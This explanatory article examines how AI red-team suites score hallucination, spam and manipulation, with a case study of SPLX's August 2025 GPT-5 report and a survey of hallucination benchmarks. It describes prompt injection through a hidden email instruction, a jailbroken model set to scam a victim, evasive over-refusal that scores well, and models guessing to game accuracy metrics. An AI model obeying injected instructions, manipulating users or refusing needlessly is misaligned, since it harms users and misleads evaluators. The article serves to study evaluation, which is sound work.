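# Measuring hallucination and manipulation in AI red-team evaluations

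## Red-team scores and the failures they count

AI red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking or questioning an AI system to find out how it fails. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The target is usually a chatbot or an assistant built on a large language model, a program that has learned to write from huge amounts of text. A red-team suite is a set of adversarial prompts or scenarios and rules for scoring the responses. Testers commonly publish a result for each type of failure, such as hallucination, spam or manipulation, and often a total as well.

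A system can score 100 out of 100 and still fail in use. The test suite may omit the request that breaks it or include that request only twice, or averaging may hide the failure. Understanding how this happens requires knowing how a tester gets from a prompt to a score and what the tester counts as a failure.

### From examples to rates

The term "red team" comes from US military exercises during the Cold War, where a red team played the enemy and a blue team played the home side. People in computer security borrowed it for those who test a network by trying to break into it. According to *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, an article from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the term came to mean mostly prompting in AI. At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, thousands of people signed up to make eight language models misbehave. Their tasks included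 extracting a fake credit card number and getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem. CSET warned that people had begun to use the term for all kinds of AI testing, although red-teaming is only one phase of it.

Red teams have traditionally delivered examples of attacks that work, with transcripts, and only gradually added numbers. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 US crowdworkers talk to Anthropic's models and try to make them behave badly. The workers made 38,961 attacks and rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined because they thought the concept too complex and subjective to fix in advance. Anthropic still compared categories of attack, noting in a policy memo that the workers judged attacks involving misinformation more successful than those involving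 digital piracy. But about 50 of the workers made roughly 80 percent of the attacks, so that difference may reflect their tastes and skills as much as the models.

Automation made larger counts possible. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) described a method in which one language model writes the test cases for another. *HarmBench* (2024) offered a standard set of 510 distinct harmful behaviours, with success rates for seven categories. It also checked older test sets for near-duplicates and found only 58 distinct behaviours among the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a popular set, so a rate computed over all 520 counts many near-duplicates.

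Red-teaming papers now normally report their results as rates. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found an attack success rate in 66 of them. Some practitioners dislike this trend. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, insist that red teaming is not safety benchmarking, because a benchmark measures kinds of harm that are already defined, while their team at Microsoft also looks for new ones. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, accept red teaming that only shows a failure is possible, but object to concluding from two rates that one system is safer than the other.

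### From one prompt to a score

In a hypothetical example, a tester wants to know whether an online shop's customer assistant, which runs on a language model, makes things up. The tester picks the hallucination category and writes a prompt in which a customer asks how long the guarantee on a kettle lasts. The assistant receives the question along with the shop's policy sheet, which covers returns but doesn't mention guarantees.

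The tester then runs the system with a system prompt, the instructions that a developer or operator places ahead of anything the user writes. The shop's prompt might tell the assistant to be friendly and to answer only from the policy sheet. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the system prompt as one of the settings of the system under test, like the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. A result therefore applies to a model with a particular system prompt. If the shop deletes the line about the policy sheet, it has a different system, and the old score no longer applies.

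Suppose the assistant answers that the guarantee lasts two years. A judge then decides whether this is a failure. The judge can be a person, a rule (such as a search for refusal phrases) or another model. Of the 76 papers in the review by Wan and colleagues, 39 used ready-made classifiers, programs that sort text into safe and unsafe, and 35 used language models as judges. Fourteen matched refusal phrases and 13 used human annotators; many combined methods. These judges make mistakes, and they also apply different criteria. In one of the review's examples, a model asked for fake news wrote a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and added that it was false. A phrase-matching rule scores this as a successful attack because the model did not refuse. A human annotator may see no plausible harm in it. Only 5 of the 76 papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none.

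In the shop example, the judge marks the two-year guarantee as a failure because the policy sheet does not support it. The tester runs 39 more prompts, and 3 of the 40 test cases fail. The category score is the share of test cases that the system passed. Here it passed 37 out of 40, which gives a score of 92.5 out of 100.

Many suites report the inverse, the attack success rate, which is the share of attack goals that the judge counts as achieved. With one attempt at each goal, it would be 3 out of 40, or 7.5 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is slightly misleading, because the rate normally counts goals, not individual attacks. If the tester runs each of the 40 prompts five times and 6 of the 200 responses fail, each on a different prompt, then 3 percent of the responses fail, but 15 percent of the goals are achieved at least once. Both figures are correct, but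 a reader cannot compare either with other results without knowing how many attempts each goal received.

The last step is the aggregate score, a single number computed from several category scores or from all test cases pooled. Suppose the same suite also contains 10 spam prompts with no failures (a score of 100) and 150 manipulation prompts with 30 failures (a score of 80). The plain average of the three category scores is 90.8, while pooling all 200 prompts gives 83.5. The shop can't tell from either number that one in five manipulation prompts produced a failure.

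### Hallucination and spam

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that the model presents as fact. A judge checks whether a statement is false by comparing it with the facts, and whether it is unsupported by comparing it with a document the model was given. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which these tests give different results. The supplied text puts the founding of Google in 2001, but the model answers 1998. The answer is correct but contradicts the document, so a judge with an encyclopedia passes it and a judge with only the document fails it. Similarly, if the shop in the kettle example really does give two years, the assistant guessed correctly, but the policy sheet still does not support its answer.

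The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes factuality hallucinations, which conflict with real-world facts, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the prompt or retrieved text. It also classes statements that look factual but can't be checked against known evidence as factuality hallucinations. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), "hallucination" used to mean text without a basis in the source, but as models grew more capable, it came to mean nearly any fluent statement that is wrong.

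Some researchers resist the wider use. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, separates hallucination from factuality and criticises earlier surveys for conflating them. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) sets out the argument that the two should be separate because factuality needs an outside authority on what is true, whereas one can define hallucination by whether the response matches the evidence the model was supposed to use. The distinction matters in practice. A law firm that wants contracts summarised needs a test of whether the summaries match the contracts, and a high score on general-knowledge questions is little evidence that they will.

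Spam is unsolicited bulk or deceptive messaging. A chatbot rarely sends messages on its own, so a spam category usually tests whether the model helps a user produce spam. This is hard to judge from a single response because the same sales email is ordinary marketing if a hundred customers asked for it and spam if a million strangers receive it. Phishing is a related category in which deceptive emails, messages or websites trick people into revealing sensitive data.

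### Three meanings of manipulation

Manipulation of users means that the model itself uses deceptive, exploitative or covert methods to influence the person it talks to, as when a companion chatbot plays on someone's loneliness to keep them from logging off. Help with manipulation means that the model produces material, such as a phishing email, that a user can use to deceive or pressure other people. Manipulation of the model means that an attacker's text makes the model act against its instructions. The usual form is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in content that the model processes. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an assistant that summarises email and a scammer whose message contains a hidden instruction to show the reader a malicious link.

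These are separate weaknesses. A model can refuse every request for a phishing email and still obey a hidden instruction in someone's inbox, and a model that resists hidden instructions may flatter its users into bad decisions. Yet all of these are called "manipulation", even within one document. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines manipulation as changing someone's beliefs or behaviour "without their full awareness or understanding". The chapter on influence deals mainly with people who misuse AI to manipulate others, but also covers the unintended effects of companion apps. A box on cyberattacks then describes prompt injection as "manipulating an AI system through malicious inputs". Readers can tell which meaning is intended from the surrounding text, but not from a column heading in a table of scores.

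In December 2026 the news site iAfrica reported on the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a collection of 17 benchmarks from the AI safety company Gray Swan. Under the heading "Manipulation", the article gave prompt-injection figures. Within 15 attacks, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 percent of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 percent. The tracker also covers manipulative "dark patterns", designs that steer users against their own interests, but the article mentioned these elsewhere and gave no figures for them. A reader who wanted to know which model manipulates its users would have found a ranking of how often attackers compromised each model.

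Sometimes one test involves all three meanings of manipulation. In a case study, Bullwinkel and colleagues used a prompt to get past a language model's safety training, gave the model a scammer's objective, and connected it to speech software so that it could talk to a victim. The testers manipulated the model to get its help with a scam, in which the model would itself manipulate the victim. A test suite could count that failure under any of the three meanings, and the choice would determine which category score changed.

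### How suites sort the failures

Classification schemes differ considerably in where they put hallucination and manipulation. SPLX, a security company, grouped both with spam when it scored OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. Enkrypt AI's *Risk Category Catalog*, the published scope of a commercial suite, spreads all three over several of its 8 categories and 35 sub-categories. A 2023 research taxonomy by Yang Liu and colleagues, summarised in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Trustworthy LLMs* (2026), has 7 categories and keeps the different meanings of manipulation further apart.

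| Failure | Enkrypt AI | Taxonomy in the MIT AI Risk Repository |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination | Performance, reliability and quality | Reliability |
| Spam | No entry of its own | No entry of its own |
| Manipulation of users | Brand, reputation and trust | Nearest entry is sycophancy, under reliability |
| Help with manipulation | Security and fraud, in the description only | Resistance to misuse |
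| Manipulation of the model | Security and fraud | Robustness |

Enkrypt AI's category names don't show exactly what each category covers. It limits its hallucination category to general factual reliability and puts invented prices or policies in its brand category. A shop's AI assistant could therefore invent guarantees and still get a perfect hallucination score, because that failure would count, if at all, under brand. The description of the security and fraud category mentions social-engineering campaigns, which try to trick people into giving up money or information, but none of its five listed sub-categories is about them. The sub-categories cover insecure code, tool abuse, prompt injection, forged network requests and model copying, so a good fraud score may be very weak evidence of how a model handles scams.

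### What a refusal is worth

Chouldechova and colleagues observe that most jailbreaking studies equate safety with refusal, and that researchers increasingly question this. Counting a refusal as a pass is reasonable when the user asks for help with spam or phishing, because the request is harmful. It doesn't work for manipulation of users, which can happen in an ordinary conversation where nobody has asked for anything the model should refuse. A model's refusals to write phishing emails are therefore no evidence about how it treats a lonely user.

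Hallucination is hard to score because a model can abstain, either by saying that it does not know or by declining to guess. An abstention contains no false statement, so a suite that counts only false statements passes it. Suppose the 40 earlier prompts drew 17 correct answers, 3 false ones and 20 abstentions. The score is still 92.5, but the model was wrong on 15 percent of the 20 questions it answered. Whether it was right to abstain on the others depends on whether those questions had answers it should have known.

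Ganguli and colleagues found the same problem in 2022. The models that their crowdworkers found hardest to attack tended to be harmless by being evasive. These models generated 16 candidate replies each time and offered only the two that a scoring model rated least harmful. One remedy is to score needless refusals separately from risky content. Scale AI's *FORTRESS*, a benchmark on national security and public safety, does this by pairing every adversarial prompt with a harmless one. A model that refuses everything gets the best possible risk score and the worst possible refusal score.

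### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of research help in judging these scores. A case report, such as SPLX's on GPT-5, describes one tester's results for one system under a particular setup. Fixed tests give many models the same prompts so that their results can be compared; Phare does this for hallucination and DarkBench for manipulative chatbot behaviour. Neither kind measures how a response affects the person who reads it, so researchers also run experiments in which people state their beliefs before and after talking to a model. Audits and observation of chatbots in use can catch failures for which nobody had written a prompt, but the observer often does not know how many uneventful conversations took place for each bad one. Other researchers re-analyse results by counting the attempts differently or giving the same answers to a second judge. Finally, statistical theory limits what can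 be concluded from a clean result by giving the highest failure rate still compatible with 40 passes out of 40.

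## A case report: the GPT-5 scores published in August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The next day, SPLX published *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025), a red-team report on the model. SPLX, until recently called SplxAI, sold automated red teaming to businesses that run chatbots. The report is a short article with two tables of scores and ends with an offer of a free scan.

SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against each of three configurations. The first had no system prompt. The second had a basic system prompt, which SPLX describes as a minimal, generic layer of safety instructions. The third had a "hardened" prompt from SPLX's own Prompt Hardening tool. The scenarios fell into four categories. Security covered jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training), prompt injection and access to sensitive data. Safety covered harmful content and misuse. Business alignment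 covered whether a company's chatbot stays on task, keeps information confidential and avoids promoting competitors. The fourth category, trustworthiness, combined hallucinations, spam and manipulation. GPT-5 scored 100 in this category with both the basic and the hardened prompt.

| Model and system prompt | Overall | Security | Safety | Trustworthiness | Business alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
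| GPT-5, none | 11 | 2.26 | 13.57 | blank | 1.74 |
| GPT-5, basic | 57 | 43.27 | 57.15 | 100 | 43.06 |
| GPT-5, hardened | 55 | 55.40 | 51.57 | 100 | 67.32 |
| GPT-4o, none | 29 | 81.95 | 20.06 | not given | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o, basic | 81 | 52.37 | 94.54 | not given | 72.03 |
| GPT-4o, hardened | 97 | 94.40 | 97.62 | not given | 98.82 |

GPT-4o, the older OpenAI model that SPLX used for comparison, had a higher overall score in every configuration. It led by 18 points without a system prompt and by 42 points with a hardened one.

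### Reading the rows

The bare model's 1.74 for business alignment means little. Without a system prompt, a model has no information about which company it is working for, so it cannot identify out-of-scope tasks or competitors. GPT-4o scored 0.00 on the same tests, and so did xAI's Grok 4 a month earlier, in SplxAI's *Grok 4 Without Guardrails?* (2025).

By October SPLX had stopped running these tests on models without a system prompt. *How Safe Is Anthropic's "Safest" Model?* (2025), its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, notes that business alignment and trustworthiness were not tested that way. That probably also explains the blank in the GPT-5 table. If so, SPLX had a baseline only for safety when it claimed that the basic prompt "massively improves trust, hallucination handling, and safety".

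It is also unclear who wrote the basic prompt. SPLX attributes it to OpenAI in its takeaways, but not in its description of the method. For the Grok 4 tests, SPLX wrote its own prompt for a finance chatbot, and in October it based the prompt on what software firms in finance usually use. SPLX therefore probably wrote the August prompt too, in which case the middle row does not describe ChatGPT as OpenAI runs it.

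### Working backwards from the total

The unweighted mean of the four category scores rose from 60.9 with the basic prompt to 68.6 with the hardened one, but the overall score fell from 57 to 55. Safety was the only category that got worse, so it must have far more weight in the overall score than the other categories.

SPLX did not publish the formula, but one can look for fixed weights that reproduce the totals. Weights of 18 percent for security, 76 percent for safety, 6 percent for trustworthiness and nothing for business alignment do so:

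- No system prompt: 0.18 × 2.26 + 0.76 × 13.57 = 10.7
- Basic prompt: 0.18 × 43.27 + 0.76 × 57.15 + 0.06 × 100 = 57.2
- Hardened prompt: 0.18 × 55.40 + 0.76 × 51.57 + 0.06 × 100 = 55.2

These round to 11, 57 and 55. In the first line, the blank counts as zero, but leaving that category out and rescaling the other weights gives 11.4, which also rounds to 11.

This is a loose inference, because three totals are too few to test a formula with three free weights, and other sets of weights also fit. But if SPLX used the same weights for both prompts, safety must have carried about 70 percent or more of the weight, and trustworthiness no more than about 7 percent. A business that cared mainly about hallucination would have learned almost nothing from the overall score, because even if GPT-5 had failed every trustworthiness test with the basic prompt, its total would only have dropped from 57 to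 about 51.

When the GPT-4o rows are included, slightly different weights (17.1, 76.6 and 6.3 percent, again with zero for business alignment) fit all six totals, but only if GPT-4o's missing trustworthiness score was about 0 with the basic prompt and close to 100 with the hardened one. A real score of 0 would be strange, since GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both got 100 with a basic prompt. SPLX may have entered a missing result as zero or used some other formula.

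SPLX may have pooled all the attacks and reported the share that GPT-5 resisted, which would explain such lopsided weights if most attacks tested safety and few tested trustworthiness. The business alignment score of 1.74 doesn't fit this explanation well. If it is a plain pass rate, it requires at least 115 test cases (2 passes out of 115). That would be roughly a tenth of a suite of 1,000, while the weights imply that business alignment made up almost none of the suite.

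The company's documentation suggests another explanation. According to SplxAI's *Model Benchmarks*, a page online on 12 August 2025, the platform gives each test a "risk priority". Failures in a high-priority test deduct more points, and the test also has more weight in its category. The category scores are therefore not simple pass rates, and a reader cannot convert 57.15 into a number of failed attacks. SplxAI's *Probe Overview* describes the total only as "a combination of individual category scores".

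### A perfect score beside a hallucination rate of one half

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) reports hallucination rates for two versions of GPT-5 Instant, the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI tested them on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions with known answers. The 15 August version had a hallucination rate of 0.49 and an accuracy of 0.46, and the 3 October version had a hallucination rate of 0.52 and an accuracy of 0.44. Each pair adds up to about 0.95, which suggests that the model declined to answer only about one question in twenty.

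SPLX's 100 and OpenAI's 0.49 can both be correct because the two companies tested different things. In April 2026, SplxAI's documentation page *Hallucination & Trustworthiness* listed four tests. One checked whether the chatbot wrongly refused legitimate questions, and another whether it gave real web addresses. A third compared its answers with a set of questions and answers uploaded by the customer, and the last checked how accurately it used the company's files. None required the chatbot to recall obscure facts. A bank's chatbot could always give the correct address of the bank's website and still get a minor painter's birthplace wrong.

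SPLX may not have used all four tests, because it scored its benchmarks with a profile for public chatbots that do not retrieve documents, and two of the tests depend on an uploaded company file. If the 6 percent weight reflects the number of attacks, the score of 100 is based on about 60 cases, and a model that fails a few percent of the time could still pass all 60. The models may also have differed, since SPLX did not specify which version of GPT-5 it tested or how much reasoning it allowed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also got 100 for trustworthiness with both prompts, so the category may have been too easy to separate good models from bad ones.

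The 100 is even weaker evidence about spam and manipulation. SPLX named both as part of the category in August, but none of the four tests covers either. SplxAI's *May 2025* (2025), a list of product updates, shows that the company introduced the category that month. By April 2026, SplxAI's *Security*, the page for another category, listed a test called "Manipulation" and one for phishing. The manipulation test checks whether an attacker can get the chatbot to ask users for their card details or talk them into running harmful commands. SplxAI's *Safety* listed tests for fake news and fraud. None of the three pages lists a spam test. SPLX could have moved tests between categories after August, but the report alone doesn't show whether the 100 includes any attempts at manipulation.

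OpenAI's addendum reports a result closer to manipulation of users. OpenAI tested whether GPT-5 Instant encouraged unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and the August version gave acceptable responses in only 50.7 percent of cases. The October version, updated to handle such conversations, reached 97.6 percent. OpenAI built the test around cases that its models handled badly, so the August figure does not mean that half of all such conversations went wrong. It does show a weakness that readers would not expect from a perfect score in a category labelled "manipulation".

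### What SPLX left out

The public report contains one example of a successful attack, a harmful request in disguised wording. It omits the other prompts, the number of tests in each category and the text of the system prompts. SPLX also did not explain who or what judged the responses, or how often it repeated each attack. Users of its platform could see some of this by opening a benchmark, which showed the prompts and the number of passes and failures. The platform's manual defines a pass only as a test that "hasn't detected the vulnerability".

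According to the version of that manual that SplxAI had online in July 2025, a language model also writes new attacks from a set of instructions for each run. Two runs of the same suite may therefore contain different prompts, which could be one reason for a large discrepancy in the GPT-4o scores. Without a system prompt, GPT-4o scored 33.78 for security in the July report on Grok 4 and 81.95 in August. SPLX did not comment on the change. With the weights inferred above, July's security score would have given GPT-4o a total of about 21 instead of 29, reducing its lead over GPT-5 without a system prompt by more than 40 percent.

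SPLX also had a commercial interest in the result, since it sold the hardening that it tested. In July it said that its hardening tool looks at the attacks that succeeded, rewrites the system prompt and retests until the model resists those same attacks. A high score after hardening is then partly a score on attacks that the prompt was rewritten to stop, and new attacks might succeed more often.

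SPLX's hardening tool raised GPT-5's security score by 12 points and its business alignment score by 24, but the safety score fell by almost 6. SPLX still wrote that hardening brings GPT-5 to "enterprise-grade safety levels", although an overall score of 55 falls in the band its own documentation labels high risk. The company published these numbers even though they contradict its sales pitch, which is a reason to think it did not simply choose them to flatter the tool.

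The best-supported finding is that the system prompt made a very large difference. With the basic prompt, GPT-5's safety score rose from 13.57 to 57.15, and the other models in SPLX's reports also gained a lot on safety. The effect on security was less consistent, and both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lower with the basic prompt than with none. One possible reason is that a system prompt gives the model something to leak. In one of SPLX's examples, Claude revealed part of its instructions. The evidence for the comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4o is weaker because GPT-4o's security score changed so much in a month.

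### How the press told it

Reporters concentrated on the low scores. CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025) gives the security score as 2.4 percent, slightly above the 2.26 in SPLX's table. Ante Gojsalic, SPLX's chief technology officer, told CyberScoop that GPT-5's performance was "terrible" and that he suspected OpenAI and Microsoft had used tests with little relevance to industry. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had used StrongReject, an academic jailbreak benchmark.

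OpenAI's October addendum reports that the August version of GPT-5 Instant avoided disallowed content in 93 to 97 percent of cases on that benchmark, depending on the type of request. Part of the gap between these figures and SPLX's 2.26 comes from what each company counts. OpenAI combines known jailbreaks with requests for harmful content and checks whether the response breaks its content policy. SPLX's security category also covers leaks of confidential data, which can happen without the model writing anything harmful. This difference does not explain SPLX's safety score of 13.57, which also concerns harmful content. Explaining that gap would require SPLX's prompts and its judge's decisions.

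SecureWorld's *GPT-5 Under the Microscope* (2025) gives the fullest account of the numbers, including the totals, the comparison with GPT-4o and the drop in safety after hardening. It calls the 11 a score for "enterprise readiness", which reasonably describes SPLX's purpose, but SPLX did not measure readiness directly. SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It's 'Nearly Unusable' for Enterprise* reports the verdict in its headline but gives no scores. It also repeats SPLX's statement that the basic prompt was OpenAI's.

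*AI Social Engineering*, an article on a United Nations University website, changes the meaning of the scores. It presents GPT-5's overall score of 11 as a failure rate of 89 percent on "security tests", and GPT-4o's overall score of 97 as "97% safety". It also reports that GPT-5 failed 43 percent of the business alignment tests with the basic prompt, but 43.06 was its score, and a higher score is better. None of the four writers mentioned the score of 100 for trustworthiness.

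### The firm and the models since

On 3 November 2025 the cloud security company Zscaler announced that it had acquired SPLX. SiliconANGLE's *Zscaler acquires Splx to enhance AI app inspection and protection* (2025) lists prompt hardening and automated red teaming among the services Zscaler gained. By August 2026 Zscaler was presenting the platform as its own "Security for AI" and still offering benchmarks of models with different system prompts.

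OpenAI (2026) scheduled GPT-5 and GPT-4o for removal from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but left them available to developers. It has since scheduled developer access to end on 11 December 2026 for GPT-5 and on 14 January 2027 for two GPT-4o versions. After those dates, most people outside OpenAI will be unable to rerun the tests.

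## Fixed-question tests of hallucination

OpenAI could calculate a hallucination rate for GPT-5 Instant because SimpleQA comes with an answer key. A judge compares each response with the known answer and marks it correct, wrong or, if the model abstained, not attempted. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the ideal model gets as many questions right and as few wrong as possible. A model that guesses more will usually get more right but also more wrong, so its score depends on how the tester combines the two counts.

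### Six scores from the same answers

Suppose a model gives c correct answers, w wrong answers and a abstentions, on N questions in total. Testers use at least six scores:

- Accuracy: c / N
- Wrong answers over all questions: w / N
- Wrong answers over attempted questions: w / (c + w)
- Wrong answers over questions not answered correctly: w / (w + a)
- F1: 2c / (N + c + w), which is the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions that the model got right
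- Penalised score: (c − kw) / N, where k is the number of points deducted for a wrong answer

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a blog article, gives SimpleQA results for two of the company's smaller models. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22 percent of the questions correctly and 26 percent wrongly, and abstained on 52 percent. The older o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly, and abstained on 1 percent. These counts give the following scores:

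| Score (percent) | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Better model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 22 | 24 | o4-mini |
| Wrong over all questions | 26 | 75 | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
| Wrong over attempted questions | 54 | 76 | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
| Wrong over questions not answered correctly | 33 | 99 | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
| F1 | 30 | 24 | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
| Penalised score, one point per error | −4 | −51 | gpt-5-thinking-mini |

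o4-mini wins on accuracy by two questions in a hundred and loses on everything else.

Testers use "hallucination rate" for more than one of these formulas. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 Instant are consistent with dividing wrong answers by all questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis, divides wrong answers by the questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it got partly right. This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. A news article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54 percent and a hallucination rate of 88 percent, but wrongly explains the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. Under that definition, the two figures would add up to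 142 percent. Under the benchmark's definition, the model was wrong on 88 percent of the remaining 46 percent, or about 40 of every hundred questions.

F1 takes abstention into account, but only weakly. It is the main score in *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. GPT-4o attempted 97 percent of the questions and got 62.6 percent of the whole set wrong, while Claude Opus 4 attempted 35.5 percent and got 16.3 percent of the set wrong. GPT-4o still ranked higher, with an F1 of 34.9 against 28.3. If one point were subtracted for each wrong answer, GPT-4o would have scored −28.2 and Claude Opus 4 would have scored 2.9. GPT-4o ranks higher on F1 because an extra guess raises the score on average whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. A model at 34.9 therefore gains on average from any guess with more than a 17.5 percent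 chance of being right.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (OpenAI and Georgia Tech, 2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucination persists in large part because of scoring. They start with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. The model gives every possible statement a probability, so it can be used as a classifier that treats statements above a certain probability as valid. They prove that the model generates errors at a rate at least roughly twice the rate at which this classifier misjudges validity. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern, so the classifier cannot work them out. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

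Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions. But under accuracy scoring, abstaining scores zero and a guess with probability q of being right scores q on average, so guessing is the better strategy however small q is. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its grading guide may still rank an honest "I don't know" below a fair response with some hallucinations. Developers who tune a model to score higher on these benchmarks therefore encourage it to guess.

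"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If a model's answer has probability q of being correct, its average gain from answering is q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only if q is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50 percent and 9 points at 90 percent. (For 75 percent the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) The paper recommends this rule for mainstream benchmarks, including those for coding, on the grounds that a few specialised hallucination tests can't outweigh the many others that reward guessing.

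The argument that accuracy favours guessing is simple arithmetic, but it is less clear how much hallucination a change in scoring would remove. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the criticism of benchmarks but also blames training on human ratings. Raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, and a reward model trained to predict their ratings learns the same preference, which new benchmark rules would not change.

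Some wrong answers are also not guesses. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that models repeat familiar human misconceptions, and a model that is confident in a misconception will answer at almost any threshold. The paper also notes that a response can fail to match the key because the key omits a valid answer, in which case the model has not hallucinated.

Penalizing errors also lets a model score well by abstaining. Jackson and colleagues deduct one point per error, so a model that abstained from every question would score 0, which would have ranked fourth out of 36 models in their first published results. Every model they tested attempted at least 42 percent of the questions, so nobody had exploited this yet. But on a 2026 version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis lists MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1 percent. By the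 formula, it must have abstained or been partly right on nearly every question that it didn't answer correctly. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of an error, which differs between applications and users, so any standard threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

### SimpleQA's successors

Haas and colleagues built SimpleQA Verified because the original SimpleQA had wrong answers in its key and many near-duplicates. Of its 4,326 questions, 119 asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded. The researchers cut the set to 1,000 questions, checked conflicting sources and balanced the topics. Some of their changes moved a model's score even though the model stayed the same. The F1 of Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 56.5 to 58.4 when they began to accept a range of values for numerical answers, then fell to 55.6 when they removed the questions that all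 the leading models answered correctly. That was still the best result in September 2025, ahead of GPT-5 at 52.3.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) presents a suite of tests that includes FACTS Parametric, which also measures what a model can recall without looking anything up. It has 2,104 questions based on what many users want to know, with answers that appear in Wikipedia. The researchers kept only questions that five openly available models had all answered wrongly. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, 76.4 percent, up from 63.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's o3 was more accurate overall than GPT-5, at 57.0 percent against 55.7, but GPT-5 declined to answer more often and was right on 64.3 percent of the questions it attempted, compared with 58.2 percent for o3.

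AA-Omniscience has the newest results. An automated system wrote its 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models answer without tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident. The main score is the penalised one with k = 1, multiplied by 100, so a model scores above zero only if it gives more correct answers than wrong ones. In November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. On Artificial Analysis's latest leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46. The highest accuracy has risen from 39 to 68 percent.

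Claude Fable 5.1 has that top accuracy of 68 percent, and its index of 46 implies that it answered about 22 percent of the questions wrongly. The benchmark's formula divides wrong answers by all questions not answered fully correctly, which here is 22 out of 32, so its hallucination rate would be about 69 percent. Readers need both figures, because the hallucination rate alone might suggest a bad model, and the accuracy doesn't show how seldom it admits ignorance. Small gaps between models mean little here. Another version of the leaderboard gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 43 instead of 46, a difference larger than the gap between second and third place.

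### Phare and the misleading question

The questions in SimpleQA and its successors are difficult, but they don't mislead the model. Phare, a benchmark from the AI testing company Giskard, adds false premises, confident users and awkward instructions, and this brings it closer to red teaming. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025), in *Phare*, tested 17 models in English, Spanish and French. The hallucination module has four tasks:

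- **Factual questions.** The researchers generated these from Wikipedia and news articles, each with a reference answer.
- **Misinformation.** These questions come from satirical and other unreliable sources, and many have a false premise. One asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National won the elections. A model answered that it was Italy and described a confidential agreement between the two governments.
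- **Debunking.** The user presents a conspiracy theory, an urban legend, a pseudoscientific claim or something similar. The model passes if it rejects the claim or expresses uncertainty.
- **Tool use.** The model has to fill in the values that another program needs, and some requests leave one out. Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, gives the example of a tool that requires a name and an age when the user has supplied only the name. The model should ask for the age, not make one up.

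The public set contains 2,833 samples:

| Task | English | Spanish | French | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual questions | 265 | 120 | 294 | 679 |
| Misinformation | 318 | 157 | 401 | 876 |
| Debunking | 224 | 177 | 179 | 580 |
| Tool use | 258 | 164 | 276 | 698 |

Giskard keeps about 6,000 more samples private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test. Some public subgroups are very small. For example, only 14 English samples cover alternative medicine and only 14 French samples cover conspiracy theories, so a perfect result on either would be weak evidence.

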